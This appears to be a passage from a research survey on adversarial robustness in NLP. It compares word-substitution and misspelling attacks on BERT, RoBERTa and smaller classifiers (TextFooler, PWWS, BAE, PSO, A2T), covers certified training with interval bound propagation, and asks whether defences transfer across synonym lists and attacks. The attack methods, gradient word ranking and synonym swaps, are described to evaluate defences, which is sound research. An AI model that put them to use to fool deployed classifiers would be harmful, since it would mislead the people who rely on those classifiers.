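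Recovered accuracy after adversarial training can also be misleading. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) added single trigger words to the front of hypotheses, using words that a search had picked because they pushed another model towards a wrong label. "Nobody", for instance, is common in contradictions, so it can make an entailment look like one. The triggers cut accuracy on entailments from 90% to 26%. After the model was trained on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers, that accuracy returned to 90%, while accuracy on unaltered entailments fell by about one percentage point.

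By the criteria of inoculation, the original data had a gap and the model had filled it. But Verma and Agarwal tested the repaired model only on the kind of trigger it had trained on, and did not search for new triggers that might fool it. The model may have learned to ignore a few familiar words at the start of a sentence, as BiDAF learned to discount a distractor at the end of a paragraph.

### Changing the test while keeping the phenomenon

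To avoid this weakness, Rozen and colleagues varied their training and test sets separately for two kinds of inference. One was dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other was numerical comparison, such as inferring from "There are 3 apples on the table" that there are more than 2.

They turned suitable sentences from MultiNLI, a large collection of inference examples, into 58 templates with slots for phrases and numbers. Crowdworkers supplied phrases for the slots, and a program combined these into about 91,000 dative and 602,000 numerical examples. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, with the key word near the top of the sentence's grammatical tree, while complex ones had more than 25 words, with the key word deep in the tree.

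The model was BERT, which had already been trained on MultiNLI and scored about 85% there. At first it did badly on both new datasets. On datives it predicted entailment almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right but only 2% of the contradictions. On numbers its accuracy was about 40%.

Ordinary inoculation seemed to solve both problems. With 4,000 examples, accuracy on dative contradictions rose to about 90%, while the MultiNLI score fell by about 2 points. The model needed more examples for numbers. It did well after 10,000 and almost perfectly after 100,000, while its MultiNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. The test sentences used different templates from the training sentences, so the model had not memorized whole sentences. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, these gains meant that the original dataset had lacked examples of these inferences.

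The controlled tests gave a less favourable result:

| Inference | Property changed between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | Main verb | Little difference |
| Datives | Simple training sentences, complex test sentences | Worse than after training on complex sentences |
| Numbers | Complexity of the sentence | Gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
| Numbers | Range of numbers | Below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

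For the test in the last row, Rozen and colleagues trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299. Its accuracy on these new ranges leveled off below 70%, even though training and testing used the same templates. The model did substantially better on numbers within the training range.

Even the accuracy the model did reach on new ranges may not have come from comparing numbers. If the premise gives an exact number, a hypothesis about the same quantity must be either true or false, so the label can't be neutral. If the premise says "more than" and the hypothesis gives an exact number, the label can't be entailment. A model can therefore do better than guessing by looking only at the wording around the numbers.

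A model could succeed within one range of numbers by memorizing results. Twenty numbers form 400 ordered pairs, and each of the two sentences can use "more than", "less than" or neither, which gives at most 3,600 combinations. With 20,000 training examples, each combination would appear more than five times on average. Success on a test with the same numbers in new sentences therefore did not show that the model had learned the inference, because it could have memorized the result for each combination.

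An earlier result from Rozen and colleagues casts doubt on their view that the failure comes from an inherent weakness of the model. The model became nearly perfect after 100,000 examples, although the numbers ranged from 2 to 999, which allows almost a million pairs. Unless the numbers clustered heavily, most of the test pairs must have been new to it.

That still falls short of arithmetic. With two numbers in each example, every number would appear about 200 times in training, often enough for the model to learn roughly where it ranks among the others. The model could then handle new pairs of familiar numbers, but not numbers it hadn't seen. Testing it on numbers between 2 and 999 that were left out of training would show whether it had learned anything more general. Without that test, the failure outside the range from 30 to 49 is at least as good evidence for narrow training data as for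 a limited architecture.

### Traces left by word substitutions

Word-substitution attacks leave statistical traces, even though the changes have no fixed position such as the end of a paragraph. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that the replacement words are much rarer than the originals. One attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and a classifier's prediction went from positive, with 99.9% confidence, to negative.

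When PWWS attacked a classifier of IMDB film reviews, it tended to replace words with ones that were rarer in the training set. The average natural logarithm of a word's count in that set was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their replacements, which corresponds to about 1,000 and 80 occurrences. Replacements missing from the training set explain only part of the difference, because the average without them was still only 5.0.

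This difference in word frequency seems to come from the synonym lists, which contain many rare alternatives to common words. The search for damaging words does not cause it, since the difference was even larger when Mozes and colleagues picked words at random and replaced them with random WordNet synonyms. In that test, a typical original word occurred about 2,000 times and a typical replacement 30 times. Attacks that draw on similar lists would also introduce rare words, so a model that exploited rarity could appear robust to several attacks at once.

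*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares word substitutions made by people with those made by four automatic attacks. Both people and the attacks tended to replace common words with rarer ones, but the shift was smaller for people. Its effect size, the difference in average log frequency divided by the typical spread, was 0.2 for people and at least 0.5 for each attack. This suggests testing models trained on automatic substitutions against human ones, since protection that depends on rare words should be weaker there.

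Attacks also differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million altered texts that had fooled a sentiment or abusive-language classifier. They trained other models to identify which of eleven attacks, if any, had produced each text. For attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the best method was right 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with about 8% for guessing.

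That method also used information from inside the attacked classifier, but a BERT model that read only the text still identified the attack 46% to 78% of the time and distinguished altered from unaltered text 87% to 94% of the time. The traces are therefore available to an ordinary classifier during adversarial training. However, these averages cover both character changes and word replacements, and visible misspellings make part of the task easy. The averages do not show how well a model can distinguish two attacks that use similar synonyms.

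### Whether trained models use these traces

Detecting an alteration is more useful in some tasks than in others. A reading model that detects the distractor can ignore it and find the answer elsewhere. Detection is less useful to a sentiment classifier, which must still classify the altered review as positive or negative, because the altered training texts include both.

In adversarial training with only two labels, a classifier could improve by learning to recognise altered texts and reversing its initial prediction for them. A successful attack makes a model choose the wrong label, so the other label must be correct. This shortcut would work only while the attacks used in training had caused errors in a model with similar initial predictions.

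Wrong labels in the altered data create a second incentive to learn shortcuts. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of Asthana and colleagues' texts found that only 48% to 52% of the sentiment examples clearly kept their original label, compared with about 81% of the abusive comments. In one example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". If adversarial training labels the new sentence negative, the model cannot fit that label by understanding the sentence, so it has to memorize the example or use some sign that an attack produced it.

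In the film-review data, every text was positive or negative, and a text whose median rating was neutral counted as a failure to keep the label. The sentiment figure therefore does not mean that half the labels were reversed. Training methods with stricter checks on meaning would produce fewer bad examples and so a weaker incentive to learn shortcuts.

Training on rare synonyms might also help without teaching a shortcut, because the model can learn what the words mean. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that replaces rare words with common words of similar meaning and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops sharply. On IMDB reviews that PWWS had attacked, these replacements alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%, so many of its errors evidently depended on unfamiliar words. Learning what "odoriferous" means from altered texts would give a model real knowledge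 of English, but little protection against misspellings or changes of word order.

Weak transfer from synonyms to other changes could therefore arise without any shortcut. Mozes and colleagues and Asthana and colleagues both attacked ordinarily trained classifiers, so their results cannot distinguish between these accounts. The results show that a model could learn to recognise attacks from incidental signs, but not whether adversarially trained models do so.

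An experiment like Wang and Bansal's on word substitution would need an attack that doesn't leave rare words as a trace. Mozes and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by allowing only replacements about as common as the original words, but this left few candidates and made the attacks much less successful. Controlling for rarity in a word-substitution attack is therefore harder than controlling for the position of a distracting sentence, which Wang and Bansal could move without weakening the attack.

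## Training against a fixed list of word substitutions

Adversarial training uses only the members of the invariance set that the attack finds, while certified training covers the whole set. In certified training, researchers try to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer, so they must specify exactly which changes they allow. This makes it a good test of the narrow-set explanation, because anyone can check whether a particular rewording was in the set.

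### The list of substitutes

Jia and colleagues based their list on the one used by the earlier genetic attack. Each word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours among adjusted word vectors like TextFooler's, excluding any beyond a distance limit. At test time, a language model also removes any candidate that reduces the log-probability of the surrounding words by more than 5. Training omits this filter, so it allows more substitutes than testing does.

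In the original genetic attack, each change affected which later changes were possible, and a replacement could itself be replaced, so the meaning could drift. Jia and colleagues instead determine the allowed substitutions from the original sentence and let each word be replaced at most once.

For the longest film reviews this still gives up to 10²⁷¹ versions, and random sampling is very unlikely to find the harmful ones. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words, and each replacement moves the model's score up or down by 0.05. In a random version most of these shifts cancel out, and the score moves by around 0.5 in total. An attack that always picks the downward shift lowers the score by 5, and a random version has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of doing the same. Jia and colleagues trained models with between 1 and 64 random versions per review, and even the best of these models was far less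 robust than the certified ones.

### Interval bound propagation

The proof relies on interval bound propagation, which researchers had already used on image classifiers. It computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. These limits hold for every allowed version of the input.

The first step puts a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among those vectors to the largest. The box then passes through a linear layer, which computes outputs of the form a·x + b. If the box has lower corner l and upper corner u, each output lies in an interval centred at a·(l + u)/2 + b that extends |a|·(u − l)/2 to either side, where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. It never reverses the order of two numbers,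 so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval.

For example, the list might allow "fine" and "nice" as substitutes in the one-word review "good". The vectors for "good", "fine" and "nice" are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). A linear layer takes a word's vector (x₁, x₂) and computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The final score is s = 2·ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂), and the model labels the review positive if s is above zero.

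| Quantity | "good" | "fine" | "nice" | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| h₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(h₁) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| ReLU(h₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 6 |

The score cannot fall below 1, so the label stays positive. With the usual loss for two labels, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the worst loss is at most 0.31. The true worst case is "fine", with a loss of 0.13. The loss bound is too high because it combines the lowest value of ReLU(h₁), which only "fine" produces, with the highest value of ReLU(h₂), which only "good" produces.

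This pessimism can make a proof fail. If the final layer also subtracted 1.5, all three words would still score at least 0.5, so the model would be robust. But the computed lower limit would be −0.5, so the method couldn't prove it.

Each word in a review needs one box, so the work grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations. Jia and colleagues computed the bounds for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

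Training minimises (1 − κ)·L(θ, x, y) + κ·U(θ, x, y), where U is the upper bound on the worst loss and κ is its weight. U may overestimate the worst loss but, unlike the loss that an attack finds, never underestimates it. The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. Starting with full-size boxes lowered the share of reviews proved robust by about 5 percentage points for one of the networks.

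Training can also make the boxes smaller. A trainable layer adjusts each word's vector before the method draws the box, so the model can learn to move a word and its substitutes closer together. Without this arrangement, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested three small networks on IMDB reviews. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, averages the word vectors and ignores word order. The second is a convolutional network (CNN), which applies filters to short stretches of text, and the third is an LSTM that reads the review in both directions. The first three columns give accuracy under the genetic attack, and the last gives the share of reviews for which the certified model is provably right on every allowed version:

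| Network | Normal training | Augmentation | Certified training | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The best model reached 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for normal training and 35% for augmentation. The proof shows that a better search over the same list could lower the 75% by less than one percentage point. The method also lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81%.

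Certified training also changed the kind of error that remained. When the genetic attack fooled the certified CNN, it changed only a couple of words. Against the augmented model, it could still succeed by changing many words at once, as expected if the small shifts from each change add up.

Augmentation did much better on natural language inference, where the attack could change only the hypothesis, a single sentence. The bag-of-words model scored 68.5% under attack after augmentation and 75.0% after certified training. With fewer words to change, fewer small shifts can add up.

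### Changes outside the guarantee

The proof covers only the substitutes on the list at test time. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran the genetic attack with and without the language-model filter, which removes about 65% of the candidates on average. Removing the filter lowered the certified CNN's accuracy under attack from 75.0% to 70.9%. This was a mild test, because training had included the unfiltered list.

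Another weakness is that some words have no substitutes on the list. The attack can never change these words, so a model can score well by relying on them, which would be a shortcut specific to this list. Because of this risk, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000 for which they had adjusted vectors. But 24,389 of the remaining words also have no substitutes, so training could still favour the shortcut. Testing with an attack that could replace those words would show how heavily the model relies on them.

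The guarantee also doesn't cover added or missing words, changes of order, or paraphrase. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work, though they thought the method could in principle handle typos. The bag-of-words model is protected against reordering by design, as meanChar was against scrambled letters, but nothing in certified training teaches the CNN or the LSTM to resist it. Jia and colleagues consider robustness to word substitutions necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

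### Other defences built on a list

A box contains a lot of space that no substitute occupies. In the worked example, the three words form a triangle that fills only half of the square around them. That triangle is their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the vectors. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used the hull instead of the box. Its method, ASCC, searches the hull for the point that does the most damage and trains the model on it. ASCC gives no proof, but it raised the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack to 79.0%, with a clean accuracy of 82.5%.

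They then took the word vectors from a model trained this way, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on top in the normal way. It scored 73.4% under attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors, so most of the robustness seems to lie in the word vectors. A likely reason is that training has made each word and its listed substitutes look alike to the rest of the network. If so, there is little reason to expect protection against substitutes that weren't on the list.

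Zhou and colleagues also use the hull, in a method called DNE. At test time, DNE classifies several copies of the text, each with its word vectors shifted at random towards their synonyms, and combines the results. Its training covers each word's substitutes and also the substitutes of those substitutes. When Zhou and colleagues left the latter out of training, accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4%. Much of this drop is due to the method itself, because once an attacker has replaced a word, the random shifts go towards the replacement's synonyms, which may not be synonyms of the original. Still, the result shows that protection can fall sharply just beyond the set used in training.

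A simpler approach makes synonyms identical before they reach the model. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) places an encoder in front of the model. The encoder groups synonyms by the distance between their vectors and gives each group a single code, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains. Replacing a word with another from its group therefore has no effect, but the encoder offers no protection against substitutes from outside the group, because they get a different code.

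Making the groups larger causes other problems. Jia and colleagues found that if every word is grouped with its neighbours, and with their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 words end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues report that grouping all substitutes gave 71.3% accuracy on IMDB both with and without an attack. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *MPAT* that such encodings can expand a category until it includes texts that belong to another.

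### Substitutes from another source

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker and the defender used the same list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) object that this is unrealistic because nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses.

Dong and colleagues had explained that they used the standard list to compare their method fairly with earlier ones, and that they left the construction of better lists to future work. They also pointed out that their LSTM did about as well under PWWS (77.1%) as under the genetic attack (79.0%), so it had not overfitted to one attack algorithm. But they had given both attacks the same substitutes, so the comparison shows only that the protection holds when the search method changes, not when the attack uses words outside the list.

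Using a fixed list is easier to defend for certified methods, because a proof has to cover a definite set. *SAFER* (2020) certifies models of any architecture against a table of synonyms fixed in advance, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still defines its guarantee by a word's nearest neighbours. A fixed list is a legitimate way to state what has been proved, but it becomes misleading when readers take the resulting accuracy as a measure of robustness to synonyms in general.

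Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much the shared list had helped. They applied three of these defences to BERT on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. In one condition the defence used the attacker's synonyms, which came from the adjusted vectors. In the other it used its own, taken from ordinary GloVe vectors. Accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% for BERT without any defence, and otherwise as follows:

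| Defence | With the attacker's list | With its own list | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 46% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 37% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 46% |

The defences lost 11 to 16 points, more than half of their benefit, when they no longer had the attacker's list. Under a second attack, TextBugger, they kept between 25% and 65% of that benefit. Accuracy on unaltered articles was slightly higher with the defender's own list, so the loss didn't come from the model getting worse at the task.

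The lists also overlapped a good deal. About 70% of the words in the defender's list appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. But protection depends on how many of the attacker's synonyms the defender had trained on, which these figures don't measure. The loss might have been greater if the lists had overlapped less.

However, the defender's list was probably also worse than the attacker's. Ordinary word vectors often place antonyms close together, so some of the loss of protection may come from training on poor synonyms. A fairer test would split one good list in half at random, train on one half and attack with the other.

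Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, obtained a very different result. They altered film reviews with one of four attacks, each with its own source of substitutes, and trained BERT with an added penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between two clouds of points, one formed by the model's internal representations of the original reviews and the other by those of the altered reviews. This pushes the model to represent the two groups alike. The table shows accuracy under attack:

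| Source of substitutes in training | WordNet attack | BERT attack | Adjusted-vector attack | GloVe attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| WordNet | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT's own suggestions | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| Adjusted vectors | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| GloVe vectors | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

The source of the substitutes made almost no difference. Training on WordNet synonyms protected the model against the adjusted-vector attack about as well as training on that attack's own substitutes did. Formento and colleagues report that this holds even when the sources overlap little, so the model must have learned something that the four kinds of substitution share.

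It is less clear what the model learned. It may have learned to depend less on any single word, which would make it insensitive to more changes than any of the lists covers. It may also have learned to discount a trace that all four attacks leave, such as the rare words that Mozes and colleagues found in other substitution attacks. The penalty compares groups of texts and never matches an altered review with its original, so it doesn't directly teach the model which words are synonyms. All four attacks replace words one at a time using a similar greedy search, so a test with paraphrases or inserted text would help decide between these explanations.

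The two experiments are compatible. The defences that Li, Xu and colleagues tested teach a model about particular groups of words, so they depend on which words are in the groups, while the penalty in *SemRoDe* does not use such groups. A narrow list therefore limits transfer most when the training method makes the invariance depend heavily on the list.

### Short lists and small networks

Li, Xu and colleagues used BERT throughout their experiment, so the loss of 11 to 16 points must come from the change of list. This is good evidence that narrow training sets weaken protection. But even with the attacker's own synonyms, the best of the three defences scored 46.6% under TextFooler, compared with 93.8% on unaltered articles. That 47-point gap must have some other cause, such as the limits of the network, the training procedure, or attacks that changed an article's true topic.

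The certified models are even harder to interpret because they were all small. Dong and colleagues argue that the unnecessary space inside the boxes can grow with each layer, so the method suits shallow networks. Zhou and colleagues left out certified results for BERT because it was not yet known whether the method could be applied to it.

Certified training seems to have been difficult even with the short list. The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, while the normally trained CNN classified 89% of unseen reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

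Giving such a network a longer list would therefore not show what it can learn. More substitutes mean larger boxes and looser bounds, so training might fail because of the bounds even if the network could represent the wider invariance. An LSTM did learn a very wide invariance in one artificial task. It had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues certified it on all 1,000 test sequences, though they found that the task needed a larger LSTM. The words in between were also irrelevant to that task, whereas almost any word in a film review may matter.

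To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train small and large networks on one list and attack both with substitutes from another. Dong and colleagues tested small networks on a shared list, while Li, Xu and colleagues tested BERT on a different one, with different attacks and limits. Comparing their figures would mix the effect of the network with the effect of the list.

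## Training on one attack and testing on others in TextAttack and A2T

The TextAttack library lets researchers train a model against one of its attacks and then test it against the others. In the paper that introduced the library, Morris and colleagues did this with an LSTM. They trained it on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review passages labelled positive or negative, and ran five attacks on each version of the model. The table shows accuracy under attack. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

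| Trained against | No attack | DeepWordBug | Pruthi | TextFooler | BAE | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.30% | 23.46% | 59.01% | 2.23% | 25.51% | 64.57% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.38% | 35.07% | 57.08% | 4.78% | 27.63% | 65.06% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 44.74% | 58.28% | 13.42% | 32.77% | 66.87% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 40.09% | 52.60% | 29.63% | 39.36% | 55.75% |

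The Pruthi attack, named after its first author, misspells words much as DeepWordBug does, but replaces letters only with those on neighbouring keys. DeepWordBug limits the total number of letter edits, while the Pruthi attack limits the number of words it changes and does not change short words. HotFlip replaces whole words, using the model's gradients to find damaging replacements, and also limits how many it changes. BAE replaces words with ones predicted by BERT.

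### What the small classifier gained and lost

Training against TextFooler raised the model's accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%. It also raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.46% to 40.09%, although TextFooler isn't designed to misspell words as DeepWordBug is. Twenty epochs of training against DeepWordBug itself raised accuracy under DeepWordBug to only 35.07%.

This may have happened because the LSTM looks up whole words. A misspelled word is usually missing from its vocabulary, so DeepWordBug in effect deletes the words that matter most to the model. TextFooler often replaces those words with ones the model has rarely seen. Either way, the model has to rely on the rest of the sentence, so learning to do that under one attack could help it resist the other. A model that reads characters or subwords might not show the same transfer.

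The protection came at a high price. Clean accuracy fell from 77.30% to 61.85%, accuracy under the Pruthi attack from 59.01% to 52.60%, and accuracy under HotFlip from 64.57% to 55.75%. This looks like negative transfer, but an attack can only turn right answers wrong, so the TextFooler-trained model could not have scored above 61.85% in any column. Dividing each figure by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survived the attack:

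| Trained against | DeepWordBug | Pruthi | TextFooler | BAE | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 76% | 3% | 33% | 84% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 46% | 75% | 6% | 36% | 85% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 61% | 80% | 18% | 45% | 91% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 65% | 85% | 48% | 64% | 90% |

By this measure, training against TextFooler helped against all five attacks, including Pruthi, where the figure rose from 76% to 85%. Someone using the classifier on text with typos should still prefer the model without this training, because it gives more right answers. The share of answers that survive an attack better shows whether the model has learned to ignore the alterations.

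However, that share can be high even for a model that has learned very little. A program that labelled every sentence positive would keep all its correct answers under any attack. It would also be right about half the time in every column, which is better than the TextFooler-trained model did under DeepWordBug, TextFooler or BAE. Since that model's clean accuracy fell to 62%, some of its apparent robustness may come from responding less to all words.

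Training against DeepWordBug reduced clean accuracy much less, but it also gave less protection against the word attacks. After 20 epochs, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 2.23% to 4.78%. After 75 epochs it reached 13.42%, so the length of training matters as well as the choice of attack. The model without adversarial training stopped training early, and Morris and colleagues did not include a model trained for 75 epochs on unaltered text, which would have shown how much of the gain came from longer training alone.

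The results in the Pruthi column don't fit the narrow-set explanation well. The two misspelling attacks make nearly the same edits, so training against DeepWordBug should have protected the model against the Pruthi attack. Instead, accuracy fell slightly, and the share of answers that survived the attack rose only from 76% to 80% after 75 epochs. But the Pruthi attack was already weak, which left little room for improvement. All of these results come from one small model and a small training set, so differences of one or two points mean little.

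### A faster attack for training

Most earlier experiments, including the two described here, tested an adversarially trained model only against the attack used in training. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, added TextFooler's altered sentences to BERT's training data. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR, a set of sentences from film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) raised accuracy under its own attack from 7.9% to 23.1% on MultiNLI.

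Yoo and Qi wanted to fill in the missing cells, but TextFooler was too slow to run repeatedly during training. Its ranking of words by deletion can take hundreds of queries for a long review. Their own attack, A2T, instead computes the importance of word i as

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁, where the gradient is taken with respect to the vector eᵢ of that word.

The gradient contains one number for each coordinate of the word's vector, showing how quickly the loss would change if that coordinate changed. The word's score is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the scores for every word. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268. Giving TextFooler the gradient ranking reduced its time to 8,760 seconds.

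A2T then goes through the words in order of importance. For each word, it considers the 20 nearest neighbours among the adjusted word vectors that TextFooler also uses, and chooses the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. It stops when the model's predicted label changes. Yoo and Qi allowed A2T 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 when they tested the finished models.

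Four limits keep the altered text close to the original:

- The replacement must have the same part of speech.
- The cosine similarity between the two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, must be at least 0.8.
- The cosine similarity between vectors for the two whole texts must be at least 0.9.
- The attack may replace at most 10% of the words.

A variant called A2T-MLM takes its replacements from a masked language model, a network trained to guess hidden words from their context. It has no limit on word-vector similarity, but the other three limits apply. Yoo and Qi included this variant because the two sources of replacements tend to fail differently. Neighbours in the adjusted vectors are usually synonyms but may not fit the sentence, whereas the masked model's suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning.

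### Where the test attacks find their replacements

Yoo and Qi also tested their models against four published attacks, all of which replace words:

| Attack | Source of replacements | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Up to 50 neighbours among adjusted word vectors | One word at a time, most important first |
| BAE | Guesses from BERT's masked language model | One word at a time, most important first |
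| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet | One word at a time, in an order that also reflects the damage each synonym does |
| PSO | Words with matching labels in HowNet | Many altered texts at once |

When several replacements fool the model, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word.

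BAE, an attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The replacement can reverse the sentence's meaning. In their example, "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad" in place of "good". They therefore discard suggestions that have the wrong part of speech or move the sentence's vector too far from the original. To address the same problem, Li, Ma and colleagues leave the original word visible while BERT makes its suggestions, and they remove known antonyms in sentiment tasks.

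Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a search in which a group of candidate texts gradually moves towards the most damaging versions found so far. It takes its replacement words from HowNet. According to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), HowNet describes the meanings of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they each have a sense with the same sememes.

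TextFooler therefore shares its source of replacements with A2T, and BAE shares its source with A2T-MLM. PWWS and PSO share theirs with neither.

### Results on sentence pairs

SNLI gave the clearest failures of transfer. These are the attack success rates against BERT, so lower is better:

| Training | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler | BAE | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 98.5% | 92.1% |
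| Against A2T | 15.6% | 76.7% | 92.2% | 75.9% | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Against A2T-MLM | 47.2% | 37.1% | 94.1% | 60.9% | 97.5% | 89.7% |
| With back-translations | 48.3% | 77.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Training against A2T cut that attack's success rate by almost 38 points but A2T-MLM's by only 1. Training against A2T-MLM cut its success rate by 41 points and A2T's by 6. The two attacks rank words in the same way and share most of their limits, so where they get replacement words must account for much of the difference.

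The BAE column supports this. Training against A2T-MLM lowered BAE's success rate by 16 points, while training against A2T lowered it by less than 1. But training against A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate by only 5 points, even though the two attacks share a source. That is about 14% of the reduction for A2T itself.

For the back-translation baseline, Yoo and Qi translated training texts into German and back, producing about as many new examples as adversarial training did. They didn't choose these paraphrases to fool the model, but training on them still lowered A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 48.3%, almost as much as training against A2T-MLM did. Most of the 6-point drop from training against A2T-MLM could therefore come from training on more varied text rather than from anything specific to the attack.

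The weak transfer from A2T to A2T-MLM may partly reflect correct answers being scored as errors. In natural language inference, a fluent replacement can easily change the right answer. If a premise describes a man eating and the hypothesis changes from "a man is eating" to "a woman is eating", the hypothesis no longer follows. A model that changes its answer here is right, but the change is counted as a successful attack. When Li, Ma and colleagues asked people to label MultiNLI examples, the people's labels matched the official ones for 90% of the originals and 70% of the versions that BERT-ATTACK had altered.

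Training against A2T-MLM would then teach BERT to ignore some differences that matter. BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.29% to 87.87%, while training against A2T left it almost unchanged at 90.16%. Accuracy on MultiNLI, which the model was not trained on, also fell, from 73.34% to 70.93%. Some of the 41-point improvement against A2T-MLM may therefore come from overstability, the fault Jia and Liang found in reading comprehension models.

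Yoo and Qi found that RoBERTa was usually less vulnerable than BERT to A2T but more vulnerable to A2T-MLM. They suggest that RoBERTa, as the better model, more often detects when A2T-MLM has changed the meaning and so appears less robust.

### Results on reviews

Transfer was stronger on some of the review datasets. The next table gives the attack success rates against BERT before and after training against A2T. MR consists of single sentences, while IMDB reviews average about 215 words and Yelp reviews about 152.

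| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 20.9% → 13.2% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 37.7% → 33.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 52.6% → 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 81.6% → 73.2% |

On IMDB, training against A2T protected BERT against every attack, and it reduced PSO's success rate almost as much as A2T's. The gains against PWWS and PSO surprised Yoo and Qi, since neither attack uses the adjusted word vectors. They conclude that adversarial training with A2T also defends a model against other kinds of word substitution.

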